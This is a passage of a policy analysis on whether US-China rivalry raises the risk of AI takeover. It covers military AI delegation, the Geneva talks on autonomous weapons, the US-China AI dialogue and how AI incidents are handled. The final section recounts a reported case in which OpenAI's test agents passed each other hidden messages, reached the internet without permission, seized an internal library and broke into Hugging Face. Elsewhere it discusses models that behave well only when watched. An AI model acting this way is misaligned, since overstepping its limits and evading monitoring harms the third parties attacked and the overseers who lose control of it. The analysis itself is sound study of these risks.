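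In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). A presidential memorandum that month also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review Directive 3000.09, according to Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Tan describes a dispute over what an autonomous weapon is, and thinks the existing definitions need only an update.

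The dispute matters because the definitions determine which systems senior officials have to review. Suppose the Pentagon decided that a weapon is autonomous only if no operator can contact it after launch. Many systems would then be exempt from the review, even though the review would be just as strict. Anyone using the directive as an indicator should watch its definitions as closely as its requirements.

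Congress has moved partly in the other direction. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that on June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the existing review into law. The bill would require autonomous systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to record how they select targets. The Pentagon would log failures and near misses in a central repository. Researchers could measure review times and override rates directly if the Pentagon let them use these records.

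But the same draft calls on the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems, and it relies on an office whose budget the Pentagon has asked to cut by two-thirds to test them. With a third of its current budget, that office would have to test more systems against tougher criteria, so the actual checks could weaken even if the written requirements become stricter.

On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston's *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026). It is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the timetable in a memo of November 30:

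| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| December 31, 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's powers over purchasing and other matters |
| January 7, 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| October 1, 2027 | Begin initial operations |

A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, if Congress passes no legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon therefore intends to go ahead on schedule with or without a new law, which is a sign of haste.

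We cannot tell from the command's existence how much it will delegate to machines. If a person steers every movement of each unmanned vehicle remotely, even a fleet of a thousand involves no delegation. But few armed forces could find enough operators to steer a very large fleet this way, so buying drones in large numbers creates pressure to let each operator supervise many of them. A single headquarters may also run the drones on shared software, and a misaligned AI that gained control of that software would control the fleet. The number of vehicles per operator would be a useful early indicator of both delegation and this vulnerability.

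### China, Russia and Ukraine

Much less is public about the other main military powers. The Arms Control Association says the Chinese and Russian armed forces are adding AI to their command systems. But there appears to be no reliable public account of which decisions those systems make or how closely officers review them.

Both sides in the Ukraine war have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflict zones but that no army has deployed them widely.

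No reliable figure seems to exist for how many autonomous weapons either army uses. "AI-assisted" can describe both software that highlights a vehicle on a pilot's screen and a drone that selects the vehicle and attacks it, so a count of "AI drones" would be a poor measure of delegation. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate their products' autonomy, and governments may prefer to understate it.

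The figures for other wars have similar limits. The Guardian's article says that Israel and the United States have carried out tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran with AI-enabled targeting systems, and that the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. It gives no source for these numbers. The numbers also show only how many strikes involved AI. Measuring delegation would require records of what people did between the machine's proposal and the attack.

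### The Geneva conference

In November 2026, countries had a chance to begin negotiating limits on autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva for a review conference. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Demand for rules had grown beforehand. In September an expert group had finished three years of work with a report that Human Rights Watch called significantly watered down, though a record number of states then supported negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) reports that 50 states asked for a strict mandate in October. They proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, followed by a draft protocol. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a binding treaty within a year. The United States suggested taking five years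 to settle a mandate.

Positions at the conference did not follow the usual alliances:

| Country | Military situation | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | At war with Ukraine | Led the opposition to negotiations |
| United States | Recent war with Iran; main rival of China | Reluctant to accept binding rules |
| Ukraine | At war with Russia | Supported or accepted a new protocol |
| Iran | Recent war with the United States | Supported or accepted a new protocol |
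| China | Main rival of the United States | Supported or accepted a new protocol |
| Japan, South Korea | At peace, with hostile or powerful neighbours | Preferred a nonbinding agreement |

France and Germany also preferred a nonbinding agreement, although both had joined the October call for a strict negotiating mandate. They may have changed their minds, or supported talks while hoping for a weak result.

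*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how negotiators weakened the text. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, treaty supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted "an instrument" that might contain both binding and nonbinding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still promised to "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. The final text asks states only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

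Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, holds the United States responsible along with Russia. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of deliberate filibustering but said American delegates had looked for a compromise. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass was either half full or half empty. The precedent is discouraging, since the previous review conference in 2021 also told an expert group to "elaborate, by consensus", according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

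A treaty would have done little directly to reduce the risk of takeover, because the talks concerned weapons that select and attack targets, and the planning agents that matter more could have remained in use. The conference is more useful as a test of whether rivals can bind one another, but it is a weak test because its consensus rule lets any country block a treaty. China could express support for a treaty without being bound by it if it expected Russia to block it, and the United States could let Russia take most of the blame. A vote in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, would reveal more about what each of them wants.

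### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The two main AI powers have made one explicit promise about nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, President Biden and President Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use them, according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). China had never said this before, according to NHPR (2024).

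Two months earlier, at a summit of nearly 100 countries in Seoul, China had declined to sign a nonbinding declaration with similar wording, AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports. China may have objected to other parts of the declaration. But the sequence also fits the argument that rivals can restrain each other, because China made the promise when its most dangerous opponent made it too.

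Neither government appears to have withdrawn the statement, but the American president who made it was about to leave office. In May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) still described reaffirming it as something Trump and Xi could do. They went further in Shenzhen that November, in the same week as the Geneva conference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement followed one in September on a channel for discussing AI safety.

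The new understanding is broader than the nuclear statement but also vaguer. In Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026), Bessent gives two versions of it: humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first would rule out a drone that attacks without review, while the second would probably allow it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

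Promises like these are only weak evidence that rivalry lowers takeover risk. No president wants a machine to start a war, so two leaders could agree on this whatever rivalry does to the rest of their armed forces. Removing an AI system from a nuclear command centre, or letting the other side watch a drill in which officers switch one off, would be stronger evidence because it would mean giving up some military advantage.

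The nuclear statement also covers only the last step before a launch. A person could make that decision with 10 minutes left, using an AI's threat assessment and list of options. Similarly, the Senate committee's draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but would not forbid its use in choosing nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid that use. A misaligned AI that could not launch a weapon itself might still be able to persuade people to launch one.

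### Whether rivalry sets the pace

Too little public evidence exists to show whether forces with a close rival delegate decisions to machines earlier than similar forces without one. States at war use AI for targeting far more than states at peace, but this comparison is misleading because a military at peace has almost no targets to select. Researchers would have to compare the share of decisions at each step of the scale, or the review time for each decision.

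The wars in Gaza and Iran provide little evidence that rivalry drives militaries to delegate decisions to AI. Israel and the United States made the largest reported uses of AI targeting in these wars, and both fought much weaker opponents that were not leading AI powers. They may have used AI more because they had many targets than because they feared falling behind, since AI lets a force attack more places in a day than its officers could find unaided. The Pentagon may have developed some of its tools with China in mind, but it used them most heavily against Iran, without pressure from a close competitor.

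Countries' positions at the Geneva talks do not support a simple link either. Ukraine was open to binding rules, although it faces a more immediate threat than almost any other country. The main resistance came from large arms producers, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also notes. They have the most to lose from limits because they expect to have the best weapons. However, a country can support a treaty to bind its enemy and still delegate decisions to machines as fast as it can in the meantime.

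The reasons that militaries give for delegating may be more revealing, because each reason predicts delegation in different places:

| Reason | Where delegation should appear |
|---|---|
| A rival decides faster because it has delegated | In planning and command, even in peacetime, soon after the rival's system becomes known |
| Jamming cuts the link to the operator | In drones and missiles, mostly where jamming is heavy |
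| Cost | In cheap weapons bought in large numbers, whatever the enemy has |
| Too few trained operators | In forces that have lost people or cannot recruit them |

Only the first of these is a race in which one side delegates decisions to machines because the other has. An enemy also does the jamming, but an army would need to respond to it even if that enemy left every decision to people. Delegation in response to jamming can be limited to the final approach, where the drone has lost contact with its operator, and need not spread to headquarters.

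Cost is the clearest reason in the American record for handing decisions to machines. The memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command gives its mission as providing cost-effective unmanned systems and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. The threat from other countries' drones also plays a part. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, who said it would not accept slow bureaucracy "when faced with a fast-moving threat". Hegseth's related memo is meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster purchasing leaves less time for testing, but it does not change how much review a person gives each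 shot.

Rivalry is more visible in command systems, the part of military AI that matters most for takeover. The "decision advantage" that the Pentagon seeks from AI is relative to an opponent's speed. If China halves the time it needs to plan an attack, the United States has to speed up just to keep the advantage it had, and human review is one of the few steps left to shorten. But the phrase is evidence only of what officials hope to gain. Better evidence would be a waiver or an order that shortened human review and cited a rival's faster system as the reason, and no such document appears to be public.

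A clear finding that militaries with a close rival delegate decisions to machines earlier would be only modest evidence that rivalry raises the risk of AI takeover. Suppose the probability of this finding is 70 percent if rivalry raises the risk overall and 50 percent if rivalry lowers it. The second figure is high because jamming and cost would produce some of the same pattern. The likelihood ratio is then 1.4, so someone who started at even odds would move to a 58 percent probability that rivalry raises the risk.

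### Whether commanders will hold back

Commanders have their own reasons to be careful. A weapon that behaves unpredictably can kill their own troops or start a fight they did not want, and a planning system that makes mistakes can lose a battle. A close rival makes such failures more dangerous, so competition might lead armed forces to test more thoroughly. On this view, autonomous weapons are still uncommon 14 years after the first American directive because militaries have been cautious.

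The slow spread has explanations other than caution. Even the most advanced American autonomous weapons were still experimental when Breaking Defense wrote about the revised directive, and military purchasing is slow for nearly everything. The planned cut to the testing office is hard to reconcile with an institution that puts reliability first. If a military withdrew an autonomous system after a failure while its rival kept a similar one in service, that would be much better evidence of caution, but there seems to be no well-documented case. Inquiries into wartime errors involving AI could produce one.

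Even careful commanders would mainly guard against ordinary malfunctions. They test whether a system finds the right targets and follows orders. A misaligned AI could pass these tests for years if performing well earned it more authority, and its record would give commanders a reason to delegate more. Competition would protect against takeover only if militaries also tested whether their systems exceed their authority when given the chance, and an ordinary contest for military advantage does not reward that testing.

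## Whether safety information crosses between the United States and China

A government that keeps people in charge of its own weapons can still be harmed if another country's AI escapes control. It therefore has a reason to warn a rival about dangers it has found, although a warning might also help the rival build better models. The safety information that the American and Chinese governments share with each other is evidence of how they weigh this common danger against their competition.

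### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the Biden administration ended without a second round. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and saw the talks as a way to manage the technology's risks, while China saw them more as a way to stabilise relations in general, like its earlier climate talks with Washington.

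In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi returned to the idea of talks between their governments on AI. On May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they had agreed to hold them, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The talks began on September 20, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security, but Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that he did not explain how this would work. Bessent told CNBC that he wanted protocols for runaway AI agents as well as for non-state groups, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報, so loss of control was on the American agenda from the beginning. Stanciuc (2026) notes in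 *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides discussed AI during wider trade consultations but kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

Trump was less enthusiastic in public. On the morning of his September 24 White House summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this with the private talks, which China's commerce ministry confirmed the same day.

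The two governments published their accounts of the summit separately. The American one is a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one comes from the State Council, China's cabinet. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
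| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

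The commitments are nearly identical. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept "AI". This probably makes no practical difference, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. If an American official took the term literally, though, the channel would exclude dangerous failures in any system that wasn't far beyond human ability.

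Both accounts leave out more important details. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Neither government promised to share test results or technical findings, so an exchange of "views" could consist of two prepared statements.

### What happened in November

On November 10 Bessent gave the fullest account of what Washington wanted. He expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, and that the upcoming Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. China's public summary did not mention testing or human command, according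 to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described their understanding on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's report of his remarks doesn't mention any session of the dialogue or progress on the channel.

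It is therefore unclear whether the promised exchange took place. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, still described it as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when both governments will have another chance to say what happened.

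There is no public evidence that the incident channel works either. In mid-November EconoTimes found nothing on who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The two governments could show that it works, without revealing anything about their models, by naming the offices at each end and announcing that they had exchanged a test message.

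### Five levels of exchange

Safety information can cross between the two countries in several ways, and some of them require far more of the sender than others:

| Level | What is publicly known | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Officials have met, and the leaders have discussed AI | Geneva, May 2024; Beijing, May 2026; New York and Washington, September 2026; Shenzhen, November 2026 |
| Published research | Researchers read each other's papers and use each other's open models | Continuous |
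| Shared test methods | Unofficial experts have compared ideas; Bessent expects governments to do so | Dubai, November 2025; Bessent's speech, November 10, 2026 |
| Warnings of specific dangers | No known case, though both governments have promised a channel | Promise made in September 2026 |
| Access for inspection | No known case | |

A meeting by itself is weak evidence of cooperation, because governments also use meetings to compete. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who value the talks for what Washington can learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government that cared only about winning might attend every session without disclosing anything.

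Published research carries much more information, but most of it has little to do with relations between governments. Companies and universities publish to win customers, staff and prestige, and they cannot stop people in the other country from reading. An open Chinese model can also help in an emergency without any decision by Beijing. According to Roytburg, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the safeguards of closed American models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help, so its defenders used an open Chinese model.

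Experts in unofficial talks have come closest to sharing test methods. More than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai on November 15 and 16, 2025, including Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports that they discussed a framework for ranking AI risks and worked on a common understanding of "loss of control". They also played through scenarios, including one about AI systems that behave inconsistently. Common definitions would make a later warning easier to understand, but these experts cannot disclose what a company has found in an unreleased model.

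The two highest levels, private warnings and inspection, matter most for takeover risk. Developers are likely to notice the first signs of a dangerous model months before they publish anything, and a private warning could reach the other country in that time. Inspection would also let the receiving government check the danger for itself instead of taking the sender's word.

### What rivals can share safely

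Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four ways joint safety research could backfire. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They compare several research areas and consider verification and shared protocols the most suitable for cooperation.

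| Area | An example | Main danger in sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | A procedure for halting a model that resists its operators | Small, since it need not describe any particular model |
| Verification | A way to confirm how much computing power a training run used | Moderate, since a badly designed check could leak secrets |
| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model can break into networks | Larger, since the results show what a country's models can do |
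| Shared infrastructure | Common software for tracking AI agents | Larger, since a hidden flaw could affect everyone who uses it |

Research that makes models follow their developers' intentions probably helps most against a misaligned AI, but it also produces better products, so rivals want to keep it to themselves. The information they can share most safely may therefore do less to prevent a takeover.

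Developers can choose how much detail to include in a warning, which makes this conflict less severe. Suppose an American developer finds that its model behaves well only when it believes it is being watched. The developer could disclose only the symptom, add the training method that caused it, or also share the tool that detected it. Disclosing the symptom would reveal almost nothing about how to build a strong model, but disclosing the training method might reveal a valuable technique.

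Rivalry can lead the United States to withhold safety information that it would otherwise share with China. Suppose the United States assigns a loss of 1,000 to a catastrophe and 100 to falling behind China. Giving China a full explanation would lower the probability of a catastrophe there by 0.1 percentage points, which reduces the expected loss by 1. It would also raise the probability of falling behind by 0.5 percentage points, which increases the expected loss by 0.5, so the United States would share the explanation. If rivalry grows until falling behind means a loss of 300, that increase becomes 1.5 and the United States would withhold the explanation.

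It might still disclose the symptom. If that achieves half as much safety and raises the probability of falling behind by only 0.1 points, the gain is 0.5 and the loss is 0.3. More intense rivalry should therefore make warnings less detailed before it stops them. Counting the messages between Washington and Beijing would not detect this change.

Companies discover most of these problems, so the governments can share little unless their companies report to them. Lim and Kok say the proposed alert system has a gap because it leaves out the private sector. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said cooperation might begin with sharing limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details, according to EconoTimes.

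### What works against exchange

The incident channel appeared during a year of growing hostility over technology. On September 8 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). According to Lim and Kok, the agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of it, and China called the accusation "groundless". *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Bessent warned at about the same time that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Less than two weeks later he proposed the alert system.

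Accusations of distillation could directly obstruct safety research. Outside testers and people who want to copy a model both have to send it thousands of questions and record the answers. An American company that cannot tell them apart has good reason to block Chinese users, including those testing the model for faults.

Washington also tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit. The restrictions allow safety warnings but may make China less willing to give them. Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that might stop it from catching up, and it could see American proposals for common safety standards as one of them. China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, with 29 countries and no major Western democracy.

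On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed restrictions of their own, in a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. The ministries say they aim to reduce the risk that AI technology escapes control or spreads improperly while allowing normal exchanges, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Fear of losing control could thus lead a government to keep its technology at home, reducing exchange instead of increasing it.

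The draft would not restrict most published safety research. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. It covers the overseas deployment of restricted models but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft is more likely to restrict private exchange. For example, a Chinese developer might need a licence to let American evaluators run an unreleased model on their own computers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect. Researchers could watch how officials treat licence requests for safety testing, because quick approval would suggest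 that the controls allow cooperation.

Some obstacles to sharing safety information have little to do with rivalry. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with a part in governing advanced AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or negotiations with China. It finds a similar problem in Beijing. If a channel for warnings goes unused, the cause could be hostility, or it could be that no office has the authority to send one. Before blaming rivalry, researchers should check whether each government can share the same information with a friendly country.

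### Statements of shared danger

Both governments have said they face a common danger. Xi said at the White House that AI development must always remain "under human control", and Bessent said the dialogue would guard against "shared risks". Such statements are easy to make at a summit where both leaders want to appear responsible.

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

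The essay is better evidence of concern than a remark at a press conference because the leadership uses *Qiushi* to tell party officials what it considers important. But it is weak evidence about whether the two countries will exchange safety information. Beijing could use the same fear to justify tighter control of its own companies or to win support for its new international organisation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, perceived danger makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If the *Qiushi* essay marks a real change, Chinese officials should begin to offer information they previously withheld.

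### The precedent of nuclear locks

The United States faced a similar choice over whether to tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons held with NATO forces. That December, two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to adopt similar protection because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

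Moscow learned the concept and the reasons for it from the speech, while the codes and detailed designs stayed secret. An engineer who learns exactly how a lock disables a weapon also learns something about how the weapon works, and perhaps how to bypass the lock. The concept alone was useful because Soviet engineers could build their own version.

David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the Clinton administration decided in the early 1990s not to share the technology with China, because officials feared it would teach China too much about American weapons. The United States was on better terms with China then than it had been with the Soviet Union in 1962, so the amount of sensitive detail involved seems to have mattered more than how hostile the countries were.

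The precedent is encouraging for sharing protocols and warnings about symptoms, which developers in the other country can act on with their own engineers. It is less encouraging for sharing methods that make AI follow instructions, because those methods can also make AI more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. It is also unclear how much the American disclosure mattered, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep nuclear weapons under central control.

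### Whether the indicator separates the hypotheses

If rivalry raises the risk of AI takeover, the United States and China should share less safety information as relations worsen. In 2026 the two governments created a dialogue while they quarrelled over chips and model theft, which fits the argument that shared fear leads rivals to cooperate. But Trump and Xi also met three times that year and agreed to keep their trade truce, so the dialogue may have resulted more from better diplomacy than from fear of AI.

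Political disputes can interrupt such talks. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. The paper argues that dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. If an AI dialogue stopped for 20 months, developers could release several generations of models before it resumed.

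Comparing US-China exchange with exchange between allies is more informative than counting meetings. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Within about a year of their founding, the institutes were sharing test methods and had access to the models. The United States and China have no known equivalent after more than two years of intermittent talks. The gap is wide enough to suggest that rivalry between states suppresses exchange, although the two relationships also differ in language, law and history of sharing intelligence. This is evidence of one harmful effect of rivalry, which other effects could outweigh.

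If the United States and China begin to exchange warnings, fear of a common danger may have outweighed competition, or rivalry may have created the need for the exchange. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a dedicated line partly because a malfunction could cause misinterpretation and escalation. Friendly governments would seldom need such a line, so a message that prevents a misunderstanding only averts harm that rivalry would otherwise have caused. The exchange may also spread capabilities, which could raise the risk even if both sides meant well.

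These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Typical content | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fear outweighs competition | How a model evaded its testers, and how to detect this | The same failure becomes rarer in both countries; exchange survives new sanctions |
| Rivalry created the need | Assurances that an incident was not an attack | Fewer false alarms, but the failures themselves continue |
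| Exchange spreads capabilities | Training methods and detailed test results | The receiver's models improve faster, with little change in their failures |

To tell whether the two governments are exchanging useful safety information or only making diplomatic gestures, researchers would need access to the messages, or at least a summary from each government. They could also check whether Chinese developers begin to run a test soon after American officials share it, and whether American developers do the same with tests from China. A dialogue that stops whenever trade talks fail is probably a diplomatic gesture. If it continues through a dispute over Taiwan or chips, it must be worth something to both sides.

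How much weight an observation deserves depends on the level of exchange. Suppose another meeting has a probability of 80 percent if rivalry raises the risk and 90 percent if rivalry lowers it. Someone who starts at even odds would then move only from 50 to 47 percent confidence that rivalry raises the risk. Suppose instead that one government puts itself at a disadvantage by giving the other a detailed warning about its own model, and that this has a probability of 10 percent if rivalry raises the risk and 25 percent if rivalry lowers it. The same person would move to about 29 percent. The absence of such a warning would move them only to about 55 percent, because it is likely under both hypotheses (90 and 75 percent).

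## How AI incidents are handled, and what crises between rivals do to that

A government can warn a rival about a dangerous AI only if somebody has noticed the danger and reported it. The handling of AI incidents is therefore a further place to look for the effects of rivalry, and 2026 supplied several cases. Five questions make them comparable:

| Question | How rivalry might change the answer |
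|---|---|
| How long did detection take? | A hurried developer may overlook weak signals, but one that fears spies may watch its systems more closely |
| How long until disclosure, and to whom? | Disclosure embarrasses the developer and may teach competitors something |
| Did the work stop? | Stopping uses up part of a lead |
| Could outsiders investigate? | Investigators see secrets that a rival would like to have |
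| Did a rival help, keep quiet or take advantage? | A rival shares the danger but may gain from the failure |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
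| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a test and advise that the test can continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software library, and takes it offline |
| July 7 | Cyber tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
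| July 19 | OpenAI receives a new alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the two events and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI had a first sign of trouble 46 days before the break-in, and it took nine days from the start of the attack to learn that its own models were responsible. Even then it was partly lucky, because the alert of July 19 was set off by agents attacking OpenAI's own computers, and OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face two days earlier only as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI's staff made the connection when they found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The two companies established this in a day because they were willing to compare records.

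OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It says the leaders in charge of incidents did not know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI kept the tests running because of a competitor's schedule, and a company without competitors can also misread early signals. The slow detection is therefore poor evidence about the effects of rivalry.

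Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped the work quickly. It ended the test on July 20, reported that the whole family of research models had been shut down by July 23, and halted training of the main model on July 25. But on July 29 its staff found another version from the same family and shut that down too. The longer pause followed in August.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate, but with limits on what they could report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day visit to OpenAI by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and talked to nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, although METR says the report discloses any important removals. The two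 sides agreed in advance not to cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its response, or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The last omission is serious for assessing takeover risk, because a misaligned AI that controls its developer's computers could interfere with the people trying to stop it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's own AI tools flagged the intrusion. GLM-5.2, the open Chinese model mentioned earlier, then helped its staff reconstruct the attack. Tom's Hardware, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. This partly supports the argument that different developers' AI systems can catch one another's failures. But the model's Chinese developer took no part in the response, and attackers can use open models just as easily.

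OpenAI's competitors in the United States were less obviously helpful. Three days after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. They needed the details to protect their own systems, but they also stood to gain from OpenAI's embarrassment, so we can infer little about their motives from the demand. OpenAI published its technical report five weeks after the disclosure, on the same day that METR published its own. Forlini (2026) covered both reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and noted that some questions remained open.

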